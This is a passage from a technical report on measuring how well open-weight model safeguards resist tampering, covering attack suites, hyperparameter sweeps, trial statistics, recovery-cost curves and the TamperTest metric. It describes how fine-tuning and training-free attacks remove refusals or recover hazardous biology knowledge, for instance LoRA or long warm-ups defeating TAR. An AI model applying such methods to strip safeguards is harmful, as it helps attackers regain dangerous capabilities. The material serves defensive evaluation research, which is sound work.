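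The main worry for open-weight models is an unknown tampering attack, but the study's predictions were all for prompt attacks. The weak correlations among fine-tuning attacks suggest that a new one would be harder to predict. The results also carried over poorly to a different biology test from AISI. For now, the study is stronger evidence for including varied attacks in a suite than for choosing any particular short list.

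Testing a variety of attacks need not take much compute. In these experiments, each fine-tuning attack took at most a few dozen training steps, while some of the prompt attacks required running the model thousands of times.

### Tampering that needs no training

TAR's suite included only fine-tuning attacks, which is a common gap. Research published in 2026 suggests that this gap matters a great deal for refusal safeguards. Kuo and colleagues tested low-cost attacks that involve no fine-tuning on models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Before these attacks, harmful requests succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in most cases. Afterwards, they succeeded between 16 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the defense, the model and the set of requests.

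*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar failures in three open-weight models. One had a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM, and the developers of another had built safety into its original training. The paper recommends testing models before release against changes to their prompts, internal representations and weights.

These results are less surprising because a refusal safeguard leaves the knowledge in the weights. If an attacker can easily stop the refusals, making fine-tuning difficult gives little protection.

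Training-free attacks should be much less effective against a model that lacks the knowledge. They are still worth running on a model that is supposed to lack it, because any knowledge recovered without training must already have been in the weights.

### Averages and the worst case

An average can hide the one attack that works, and how well it hides it depends on how many similar attacks the suite contains. Suppose that an evaluator runs 28 attacks, the number in the first version of TAR's paper. Twenty-six leave the model guessing at 25 percent, and two LoRA attacks bring it to 65 percent. The mean is

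(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 27.9 percent,

while the maximum is 65 percent. If the evaluator adds 20 more variants of an attack that fails, the mean drops to 26.7 percent, although the model is no safer than before.

Qi and colleagues criticized the average in TAR's original results for giving very little weight to the most effective attack. Twenty of the 28 attacks trained on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense. They argue that an average should account for groups of similar attacks.

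One way to account for clusters is to average within each family of attacks first, and then average the families:

family mean = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_F) / F,

where m₁ is the mean accuracy after attacks in the first family, and F is the number of families. If the 28 attacks form five families and LoRA is one of them, the result is (4 × 25 + 65) / 5 = 33 percent. If the evaluator recognizes only two families, full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, it is 45 percent. Adding more variants of a failed attack no longer changes the answer, but the way the evaluator divides the families does. The maximum stays at 65 percent throughout.

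The same average can come from very different results. TAR scored 28.1 percent on biosecurity before any attack and 35.2 percent on average afterwards. If 22 attacks had no effect and four restored the model completely, the average would be 34.6 percent, the same as if every attack raised accuracy by 6.5 points. The model would be badly broken in the first case but fairly secure in the second. Tamirisa and colleagues also published results for each attack, which readers need to tell these cases apart. They describe accuracy as near guessing after nearly all of the attacks, so the pattern is closer to a few large failures.

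The maximum can only rise as an evaluator adds attacks, so a defense tested against 40 attacks will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested against five. Maximums are comparable only when the defenses have been tested against the same attacks.

Besides its uses in comparing defenses and judging the risk of accidents, a mean says something about an attacker's effort. Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the worst case as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need to do. The share of attacks that succeed measures this more directly. If an attacker tries N different attacks in random order and K of them work, the average number of tries up to the first success is

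(N + 1) / (K + 1).

This comes to 9.7 tries if two of the 28 attacks succeed and 1.9 if 14 do. But few attackers would choose at random. LoRA is a standard method for people with modest hardware, so many attackers in this example would succeed on the first try.

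## How hard to search for the attacker's best settings

An attacker whose first settings fail can change them and try again, so what matters is the damage at the best settings. If D(s) is the average damage that an attack does with settings s, and s₀ is the default, then

D(s₀) ≤ max over s of D(s).

An evaluator who runs an attack only at its default settings gets a lower bound on what the attack can do. The gap between that result and the attack's best result may be small or very large, and one result isn't enough to tell which. Default settings usually come from an earlier paper, where they worked on another model. A defense can also change which settings work, as TAR did when it disrupted attacks that started abruptly. Evaluators therefore run a sweep, which tests the attack at many different settings.

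### The steps of a sweep

The evaluator first chooses which attack settings to vary and the range of each. A search program then picks one combination, runs the attack, and scores the resulting model for harmfulness and general ability. The program repeats this for a fixed number of trials. The evaluator then discards the models that lost too much general ability and picks the most harmful of the rest.

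In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues used Optuna, an open-source search program, to run 40 trials for almost every pairing of a model with an attack, and 30 for two larger models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Each trial of a fine-tuning attack used a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ that either stayed constant or fell gradually, one of six step limits from 16 to 1,024, and one of three formats for the training examples. LoRA attacks also varied the rank.

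They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Optuna searched only for the highest harmfulness score. They then dropped every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10 percent of its original value, so that a broken model would not count as a success.

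Because the limit applied only at the end, the search may have used many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that penalized loss of ability from the start might find a stronger usable attack in the same number of trials.

More trials don't help if the setting that works is outside the search space. TamperBench's sweeps could not have found the long warm-up that defeated TAR, because they don't vary warm-up length. The researchers also fixed the optimizer, but they tested that choice by running 70 trials of each of three versions of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original version's best harmfulness scores were around 0.63. Allowing two more optimizers produced no stronger attacks, while increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores to around 0.7. Fixing the optimizer therefore probably made little difference on this model, although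 a defended model might respond differently.

The scale on which the program samples a setting also affects its chance of finding values that work. Suppose an attack works only at learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the program samples evenly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ on an ordinary scale, only 2 percent of trials will land in that range, and 40 trials will have a 55 percent chance of hitting it at least once. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold increase the same share of trials, 16 percent will land there, and 40 trials will almost certainly hit it. TamperBench samples learning rates on a logarithmic scale.

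### How many trials are enough

If the program picks each trial's settings independently at random, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of the search space that works. The formula for repeated runs with different seeds is the same, except for the meaning of p.

| Share of settings that work | Chance of a success in 5 trials | Chance of a success in 40 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
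|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 98.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 299 |

Five trials are enough to find a weakness that half of all settings expose, but will usually miss one that only a tenth expose. Forty trials will nearly always find the rarer weakness, but will usually miss one that only a hundredth of settings expose.

If all 40 trials fail, the evaluator can work out how common successful settings might still be. The largest share that is consistent with 40 failures at the 95 percent confidence level is the solution of

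(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05,

which is p = 0.072, or about 7 percent. If 7 percent of settings really did work, an attacker trying settings at random would need about 14 tries on average. A clean result from 40 trials is therefore compatible with a safeguard that someone could break over a weekend.

This calculation holds only if a good setting works every time. Against TAR and RepNoise, the same settings worked with some random seeds and failed with others. If a tenth of settings can work, but each succeeds in only 30 percent of runs, the chance of success per trial is 3 percent. The chance of at least one success in 40 trials is then 70 percent, rather than 98.5 percent.

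### The expected best score

Counting trials as successes or failures ignores how harmful each model became. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed a curve that uses all the scores. It shows the expected best score after one random trial, two, and so on, up to the number run. They designed it to compare ordinary language models, but it also works for attacks.

Suppose that an evaluator has run N random trials, and let P(V ≤ v) be the share of them that scored v or less. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all score v or less is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is the average of the possible values, weighted by those chances:

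E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over every distinct score v in the sweep.

The curve can show that a defense has reduced the share of settings that work for the attacker without making the resulting model less harmful when they do. In a hypothetical example, an attack leaves either model with a harmfulness score of 0.8 when it works and 0.1 when it fails. It works with 50 percent of settings on the undefended control but only 5 percent on the defended model.

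| Trials | Expected best score, undefended control | Expected best score, defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

An evaluator who stopped at five trials would report a strong defense, while one who ran 40 would report a weak one. Each would be right about an attacker who ran the same number of trials as they did. Similarly, Dodge and colleagues found that the simpler of two text classifiers had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, but the more complex one overtook it with more.

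The formula has a bias that favors the defense. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that on average it underestimates the best score whenever n is greater than one and the scores vary. The reason is that it works as if the researcher drew scores from the list with replacement, so the same poor trial can come up repeatedly. They give an unbiased version that draws without replacement. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N, it is

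E[best of n] = Σ vⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and j runs from n to N.

For example, suppose nine of ten trials score 0.1 and one scores 0.8. For a search of five trials, the original formula gives an expected best score of 0.39, and the unbiased one gives 0.45. For all ten trials, they give 0.56 and 0.80. An underestimate matters little when researchers compare text classifiers, but in a tamper-resistance test it makes the attacker look weaker.

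Even an unbiased curve can be far off if it is based on few trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same pair of classifiers and got opposite answers about whether one ever beat the other. Error ranges for such curves are usually made by resampling the existing trials, but Tang and colleagues found that, for the best of 20 trials, ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time. Lourie and colleagues derived bands that have the correct coverage for random search. They suggest treating the evidence that one method beats another as strong when there is a gap between their bands along a substantial part of the curve. Evaluators could compare a defended model and its control in the same way.

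Dodge and colleagues make no claims about searches longer than the one a researcher has run. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, offer a way to extrapolate. They argue that near the best settings, the score falls off roughly as the square of the distance from the optimum, with normally distributed noise from the seed. Without the noise, the chance that a random trial comes within ε of the best possible score is proportional to

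ε^(γ/2),

where γ is the effective number of settings, meaning those that matter near the optimum. To halve the remaining gap, a random search needs about 2^(γ/2) times as many trials. That is twice as many if two settings matter and eight times as many if six do.

This theory closely matched 1,024 training runs on each of three ordinary tasks, and Lourie and colleagues used it to extrapolate from samples of 48. It might work less well on a defended model. If a defense makes most attacks fail abruptly and leaves only a narrow range of settings that work, a short sweep may contain no trials near the optimum from which to extrapolate.

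### Searches that use earlier results

TamperBench's search is adaptive, meaning it uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured how much this can help. They gave nine search methods 24 hours of processor time each to improve the training of a small language model. The starting settings had an error of about 0.991 bits per byte of text. Random search reduced this to 0.9873, and TPE, an adaptive method available in Optuna, reduced it to 0.9768, nearly four times the improvement.

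Part of TPE's advantage came from avoiding settings that needed too much memory, which stopped 56 percent of the random trials but only 11 percent of TPE's. The advantage may therefore be smaller in a sweep where few runs crash. An adaptive search also needs some failed attacks to score closer to success than others. If they all score about the same, the search has little basis for choosing which region of settings to try next.

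The formula for the expected best score isn't valid for adaptive search. It assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution, so any five of them were equally likely to be the first five. In an adaptive search, the settings for trial 40 depend on the previous 39 results, and later trials tend to be better because the program has narrowed its search. Applying the formula mixes these later trials into the estimate for a five-trial search, which makes short searches look more effective than they are.

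The 7 percent bound has the same problem. After a few failures, an adaptive program may concentrate on a region that scored slightly better and leave most of the space unexplored. Hossain and colleagues describe their 40 trials as independent, but they chose the settings by Bayesian optimization, which is adaptive, so the bound would not strictly apply to a model that withstood all 40.

An evaluator can get a valid curve for an adaptive search by repeating the whole search several times and averaging the best score reached after each number of trials. Ten repeats of a 40-trial search take 400 training runs, which is more than most evaluators can run for every attack. As a compromise that takes fewer runs, the evaluator can choose the first 20 settings at random and let the program adapt from there. If the 20 random trials all fail, they support a valid upper bound of 14 percent, and the adaptive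 trials still have a good chance of finding a weakness that random search would miss.

### Luck in the winning trial

A sweep corrects an underestimate of the damage, but picking the highest score introduces an overestimate. Each score combines the true effect of the settings with some luck, and the highest score is likely to include more good luck than the others.

Suppose that 40 settings are all equally effective, with a true harmfulness of 0.50, and that luck adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 40 such draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning trial will score about

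0.50 + 2.16 × 0.05 = 0.61.

If the evaluator reruns the winning settings, the expected score is 0.50 again. The bias grows with the number of trials, so a more thorough sweep will overstate the winning score by more unless the evaluator reruns those settings.

The right check depends on where the luck came from. If the winning model did well because its harmful answers happened to suit the test questions, the score is a measurement error, and the evaluator should test the same model on new questions. If the luck came from the seed, the order of the examples may have produced a model that really is more harmful, which an attacker can keep and upload. Rerunning the settings with new seeds shows how often they work, but a lower average in the reruns doesn't make the first model less harmful.

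Selection can also weaken the utility constraint. If a model answers 45 percent of 560 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and a 10 percent relative drop is 4.5 points. Some models that have lost too much ability will therefore pass by luck, and if they are also the most harmful, the evaluator will select one of them. Retesting the selected model on new general-knowledge questions would catch many of these cases.

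Hossain and colleagues report the highest score among the trials that met the constraint, which tends to bias the result upward. This bias is unlikely to explain the large rise in harmfulness on every model they attacked, but it could easily account for a difference of a few hundredths between a defended model and its control.

Another protection is to choose the attack by one criterion and measure the outcome by another, on questions set aside in advance. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) did this to test an unusual defense, which lets the attacker remove the model's refusals but trains the model to then give plausible answers with serious mistakes. Russinovich derived a new attack for each defended model and measured the accuracy of its answers only after the attack had passed an acceptance test. The hazardous requests in the final test were not in the defense's training data.

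### Equal searches for the control and the defense

The undefended control needs as thorough a search as the defended model. Suppose that an attack with default settings brings the control to a harmfulness score of 0.60 and the defended model to 0.30, while a full sweep brings them to 0.85 and 0.80. The defense seems to halve harmfulness when both models are attacked with default settings, but reduces it by only 0.05 when both get a full sweep. If the evaluator sweeps only the defended model, it scores 0.80 against the control's 0.60, and the defense seems to make the model more dangerous.

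The opposite mistake is to tune an attack on the control and apply the best settings unchanged to the defended model. This tests only whether the defense blocks one configuration, which may be easy.

Equal treatment can also mean tuning the defenses, since the settings in a defense's original paper may not suit a new model. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a study of unlearning, describes an initial search of 50 trials for every unlearning method on one benchmark, starting from the settings recommended in the method's own paper. Starting there ensures that the search's best result is at least as good as the result at the recommended settings. Sweeps of attacks could start from published settings for the same reason.

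Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses, a version of TAR and Booster. Booster trains the model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would improve its harmful answers less. Tuning a defense takes a lot of compute because the evaluator has to train a new defended model in each trial and then attack it. Searching 30 defense settings with a 40-trial attack sweep for each would take 1,200 attack runs for one defense on one model.

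The researchers avoided most of this work by holding the attack constant while they tuned the defense. They took a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, and found its strongest settings in a 40-trial sweep on the undefended model. They then searched for the defense settings that best resisted that one attack. Finally, they swept the settings of both the weakened and full-strength attacks again on the tuned models.

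Against the weakened attack, tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuning the TAR version lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The tuned defenses also did less damage to general ability in five of six cases. Against the full-strength attack, however, every defended model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, whether or not its defense was tuned.

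Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is a real gain, because it held up when the researchers searched again for the weakened attack's best settings. It could help against accidental damage, where a small amount of harmful data slips into an otherwise harmless dataset. It offers little protection against someone who can use more harmful data and train for longer. The experiment does not show whether tuning Booster against the strong attack from the start would have worked better.

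### Matching the search to an attacker

The number of trials in most sweeps depends on how much compute the evaluator has. TamperBench's main comparison ran eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials per attack on each model, for a total of 6,720 training runs. An attacker usually cares about only one model, and could use the same number of runs to try 840 trials of each attack on it.

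Trials also differ in how much computing power they take. TamperBench includes a ninth attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt and takes seven to eight times as much computing power as a fine-tuning run. Hossain and colleagues ran it only at settings recommended in earlier work. It did comparatively little harm to models with seven or eight billion parameters, but that may be partly because they did not search for better settings. With the same computing power for each attack, this one could be run about five times for every 40 fine-tuning trials.

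A better way to set the number of trials is to start with a specific attacker. Someone who rents one processor for a 48-hour weekend and uses an attack that takes half an hour can run 96 trials. An evaluator who wants to claim resistance to that person should run at least as many, or use a more efficient search.

The attacker's knowledge can matter as much as computing power. In the *Fool's Gold* tests, Russinovich attacked the defended Qwen3-14B and sampled 64 answers to each request. Combining the elements on which those answers agreed produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of requests. With the same model and number of samples, the figure was 41.7 percent for an attacker who could check every element perfectly. A result for this defense therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker can verify.

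AI agents make it less plausible to assume, as evaluators often have, that less skilled attackers will stick to default settings. In some experiments, Ferreira and colleagues let language models run the search. An agent that could edit the training code did much better than one that could only suggest values for 14 fixed settings, which barely improved on the starting point. With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent reached an error of 0.9770, almost the same as TPE's 0.9768. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 revised some of the proposals of a conventional adaptive method. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents developed stronger prompt attacks than a conventional search found by tuning the settings of existing attacks.

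Neither study had agents tamper with a model's weights, so their evidence is indirect. But a fine-tuning attack is an ordinary training run with a score at the end, much like Ferreira and colleagues' task. Newer models are also more capable than Opus 4.6. An agent that edits code can also go beyond the evaluator's search space. It could plausibly find something like the long warm-up that defeated TAR, even if its user doesn't know what a warm-up is.

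Even without agents, an unskilled user can benefit from someone else's search. According to Russinovich, copies with the refusals removed appear within days of essentially every popular model's release. An evaluator testing safeguards on a widely used model should therefore search as hard as the most capable person likely to publish a tampered copy. A fixed sweep is still useful for comparing defenses, but a test against that attacker should also include a search by an expert or an AI agent free to change the training code.

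## Measuring durability by the cost of recovery

A sweep with a fixed budget finds the most damage an attack can do within that budget, but it doesn't show whether an attack could do the same damage with a much smaller one. Suppose two defended models both answer 65 percent of hazardous questions correctly after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. If the first reached that level after 20 steps and the second after 900, the second model's defense was far more durable.

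A recovery curve shows this difference. It plots the tampered model's restricted capability against the budget the attacker has spent so far. If a_s(b) is the capability after an attack with settings s has used budget b, the cost to recovery is the smallest b at which

a_s(b) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. With a threshold of 65 percent, the two models in the example have costs of 20 and 900 steps.

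### Combining many runs into one curve

Every combination of attack settings has its own recovery curve, and the curves often cross. In this invented example, a high learning rate recovers some knowledge quickly but then starts to damage the model, while a low one takes longer but eventually recovers more.

| Steps | Accuracy, high learning rate | Accuracy, low learning rate | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
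| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 45% | 27% | 45% |
| 200 | 52% | 44% | 52% |
| 500 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% | 68% |

The last column is the envelope of the two curves, which is the best result that any tested settings achieve within a given budget:

A(b) = max over s and b′ ≤ b of a_s(b′).

The maximum includes smaller budgets b′ because an attacker can save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. Only models that meet the utility constraint count. In the example, an attacker needs at most 50 steps to reach 40 percent, using the high learning rate, and at most 500 steps to reach 60 percent, using the low one. An evaluator who tested only the high rate would have concluded that the model never reaches 60 percent.

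Long runs can misrepresent what an attack achieves on a small budget. If the learning rate decays over 1,000 steps, it is still high at step 200, and the model at that point is often worse than one from a run designed to finish at step 200. Evaluators therefore also need some short runs to get the small-budget end of the curve right. TamperBench's sweeps include short runs, with step limits from 16 to 1,024, but Hossain and colleagues report only the most harmful result for each attack. Grouping the same trials by step limit would give a rough envelope with little extra work.

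A measured cost of recovery is an upper limit on what the best attacker would need, because untried settings might work sooner. It covers only the successful run, so it leaves out the failed trials an attacker would go through to find working settings if nobody had already published them.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold can be a fixed score, such as 60 percent on WMDP, or a share of the ground that the defense took away:

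τ = a₀ + f · (a_c − a₀).

Here a₀ is the defended model's score before the attack, a_c is the undefended control's score, and f is the share recovered. If the defended model starts at 25 percent and the control scores 71 percent, half recovery is 48 percent and nine-tenths recovery is about 66 percent. Measuring recovery as a share makes it easier to compare models whose scores differed to begin with.

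Full parity with the control, where f = 1, is a common choice but an unstable one. Learning often slows as a model approaches its ceiling. If the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, with k setting the pace, the cost of closing a share f of it is

b = k · ln(1 / (1 − f)).

With k = 100 steps, closing half of the gap takes 69 steps, 90 percent takes 230, and 99 percent takes 461, and the gap never closes completely. When the threshold is near parity, an error of one or two points in measuring the control can therefore change the step count by hundreds. Publishing the whole curve, or the step counts at two or three thresholds, avoids depending on a single count that is this sensitive to error.

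The curve's precision also depends on how often the evaluator tests the model. An evaluator who tests every 100 steps might learn that the model recovered between steps 200 and 300, but not exactly when. If the model recovers within 16 steps, as models did in some of Che and colleagues' attacks, the first test comes too late to show how quickly it recovered.

Frequent checks can make recovery look faster than it is, because each one is another chance for the model to cross the threshold by luck. A model whose true accuracy is 55 percent has about an 18 percent chance of scoring at least 60 on a test of 100 questions. In ten checks with independent errors, the chance that it does so at least once is about 87 percent. Retesting on new questions after the first crossing would catch most of these false alarms.

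### Runs that never recover

If a run ends before the model reaches the threshold, the number of steps needed for recovery is unknown but greater than the limit. Suppose five runs have a limit of 1,000 steps. The model recovers after 150, 400 and 700 steps in three of them and does not recover within the limit in the other two. Leaving out the two failures gives a mean of 417 steps, which makes the defense look weaker than it was. Counting them as 1,000 gives a mean of 650, which is still too low. The median is 700 however many steps the two unfinished runs would have needed. A determined attacker would care most about the run that took 150 steps.

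A failed attack sets a lower bound only for the settings it used. TAR, for instance, withstood some abrupt attacks but not a gentler one of the same length. A result of "more than 1,000 steps" should therefore read "more than 1,000 steps with the settings tested".

### TamperTest's average over the attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) summarize the whole course of an attack in one number in *TAMPERTEST*, instead of reading the effort needed for recovery from the curve. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state, a difference missed by testing only at the start and end.

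Their framework runs four full-parameter fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. The attacks use different training text: biology papers, synthetic conversations about biology, the hazardous text that accompanies WMDP, and harmless text followed by hazardous text. The framework tests the model at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong at step t. Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance score is

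TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t),

and the tamper resistance integral is the area under that score over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

Over 500 steps this area would normally be well above 1. The published values are all below 0.4, so they must be averages, with the area divided by the length of the attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the safety and capability measures at each step before averaging, because averaging them separately can give a positive score to a model that is never both safe and capable. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but incapable for half of the attack, and perfectly capable but unsafe for the other half. Each measure averages 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, while the average of the products is zero.

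They ranked eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that each have a different defense. One uses TAR, one uses latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, and one uses representation rerouting (RR), which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous material.

| Rank | Model | Defense | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
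| 1 | Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed found no relationship between size and rank. They suggest that Phi-3 did well because of its carefully selected synthetic training data, and conclude that TAR makes the model safer by making it less useful.

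A low score is ambiguous because the metric rates a dangerous model and a useless one almost equally. A capable model with no defense might answer 70 percent of hazardous questions and 65 percent of general questions correctly, for a score of 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. A broken model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25 percent right on both, for a score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. A high score is still informative, since a model with an ideal defense, at 25 percent on hazardous questions and 65 percent on general ones, would score 0.49.

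TAR is an extreme case. Its safety averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8 percent of hazardous questions correctly, far fewer than guessing would produce. Its general accuracy averaged 14 percent. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer at all, which the safety measure counts as safe behavior. The paper gives TAR's integral as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text, but TAR ranks last with either value.

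The integral also doesn't show when a model recovered, or whether it had anything to recover. A model with 65 percent general accuracy has an integral of 0.341 if its accuracy on hazardous questions stays at 25 percent for 250 steps and then jumps to 70 percent. A model with the same general accuracy that stays at 47.5 percent on hazardous questions throughout has the same integral, although the attack had no effect on it. For the undefended models in the ranking, the score may mostly reflect how much biology they knew before the attack.

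LAT's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model is too small to mean much, and the undefended model is Llama 3.1, while the defended models are versions of Llama 3. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size in their attacks on Llama 3.1, its integral fell from 0.314 to 0.292, a change more than four times as large as LAT's lead. Halving the batch size also halved the amount of text the attacker used, which one would expect to raise the integral, if anything.

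Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the standard error at 70 percent accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points. That is enough to move the score by 0.03 when general accuracy is 65 percent. The models all answered the same questions, so some of this error cancels in comparisons between them, but probably not enough to separate third, fourth and fifth place.

All the attacks also used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that the rankings are robust because they changed little across the four attacks, but they varied the batch size on only one model. Each score therefore describes an attacker who tries one configuration. Their separate curves for safety and capability are more useful than the rankings because they show whether a model recovered its knowledge or broke.

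### Steps, examples and tokens

Like most of the literature, TamperTest measures the attack in steps. Steps are easy to count, but each one processes a batch of examples, so step counts are hard to compare when batch sizes differ. A larger batch gives the attacker more data per step and a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compiled the largest fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier papers on hazardous biology knowledge. The longest ran for 3,000 steps with a batch size of one, for a total of 3,000 examples. TAR's tests ran for 500 steps with batches of up to 128, so they may have processed up to 64,000 examples. Counting steps makes the longest attack look six times as demanding as TAR's, even though it may have used less than a twentieth as many examples.

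The number of distinct examples matters separately, because an attacker can train on the same ones repeatedly. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack made two passes through 80,000 examples, for a total of 160,000 presentations over 10,000 steps in batches of 16. For an attacker who has to collect or write hazardous text, the relevant figure is 80,000. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting the data is a serious obstacle. The answer probably depends on the subject, since much biology research is freely available and working instructions for a weapon are not.

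Examples also vary in length, from a short question to several pages of a paper, and counting tokens corrects for this. In the TamperTest attacks, a batch has eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 500 steps process at most 8.2 million tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model recovered its biology knowledge in 50 steps, but each step used 260,000 tokens of biology and about as many of other text. Those 50 steps therefore processed about 26 million tokens, about three times as many as the 500 steps in TamperTest.

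### Operations and money

A token costs more to process in a larger model. To compare attacks on models of different sizes, evaluators can convert tokens into arithmetic operations with a standard rule:

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the gradients takes about four more. LoRA needs only about four operations in total, because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights.

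O'Brien and colleagues' attack fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens. By this rule, it took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The developers had pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The attack therefore used about 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute, or 0.05 percent. A search of 40 such runs would use only about 2 percent.

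The rule leaves out some of the computation in real training. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in pretraining, mainly because their program saved memory by computing some intermediate results twice. That raises the pretraining total to 3.14 × 10²² operations. Dividing this measured total by the attack's theoretical total would give a ratio of about 2,500 instead of 1,800, so both totals need to be calculated the same way.

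The table applies the rule of six to attacks from three papers. It includes Shilov and colleagues' attacks on a model protected by ordinary unlearning and on one trained with their own method, selective gradient masking.

| Attack | Steps | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, unlearning | 50 | 26 million | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Shilov and colleagues, gradient masking | 350 | 182 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
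| Dahlgren and Muhamed, 8-billion-parameter model | 500 | 8.2 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The attack on the gradient-masking model used 22 times as many tokens as the TamperTest attack but fewer operations, because the model has only 254 million parameters.

Money is the easiest unit for a policymaker to understand, but a dollar figure depends on prices and on how efficiently the attacker uses the hardware. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $100. Pretraining took about 15,600 hours on similar H100 processors, or $47,000 at the same price. The attack used 0.2 percent as much processor time as pretraining, which is four times the percentage measured in operations. An attacker with more efficient code could presumably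 have spent less.

Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost is roughly consistent with the figure of $100 for 10,000 steps, although that run took most of a day. For models of this size, computing costs will stop few attackers. Collecting data, finding training settings and checking the results may take more of their effort, but no one has a good unit for measuring it.

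### The gap between claims and outside tests

Casper and colleagues compared the durability reported in defense papers with the results of other researchers' tests. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defenses have held for only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues cite this finding with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look like a factor of ten or more. The original gives one figure in examples and the other in steps, so the size of the gap depends on the batch size. With batches of 64, 10,000 examples take only 156 steps, and a defense that survives several hundred steps has lasted longer than that. With batches of four, they take 2,500 steps, and the gap is large.

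Some of the gap is real, though, because it also appears when the units match. TAR's developers first claimed it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues broke it in 1,000. RepNoise failed within the 10,000 examples its developers claimed it could withstand. A gap in this direction is expected, because developers can only report the least training they found would break the safeguard, and further searching can only lower that amount.

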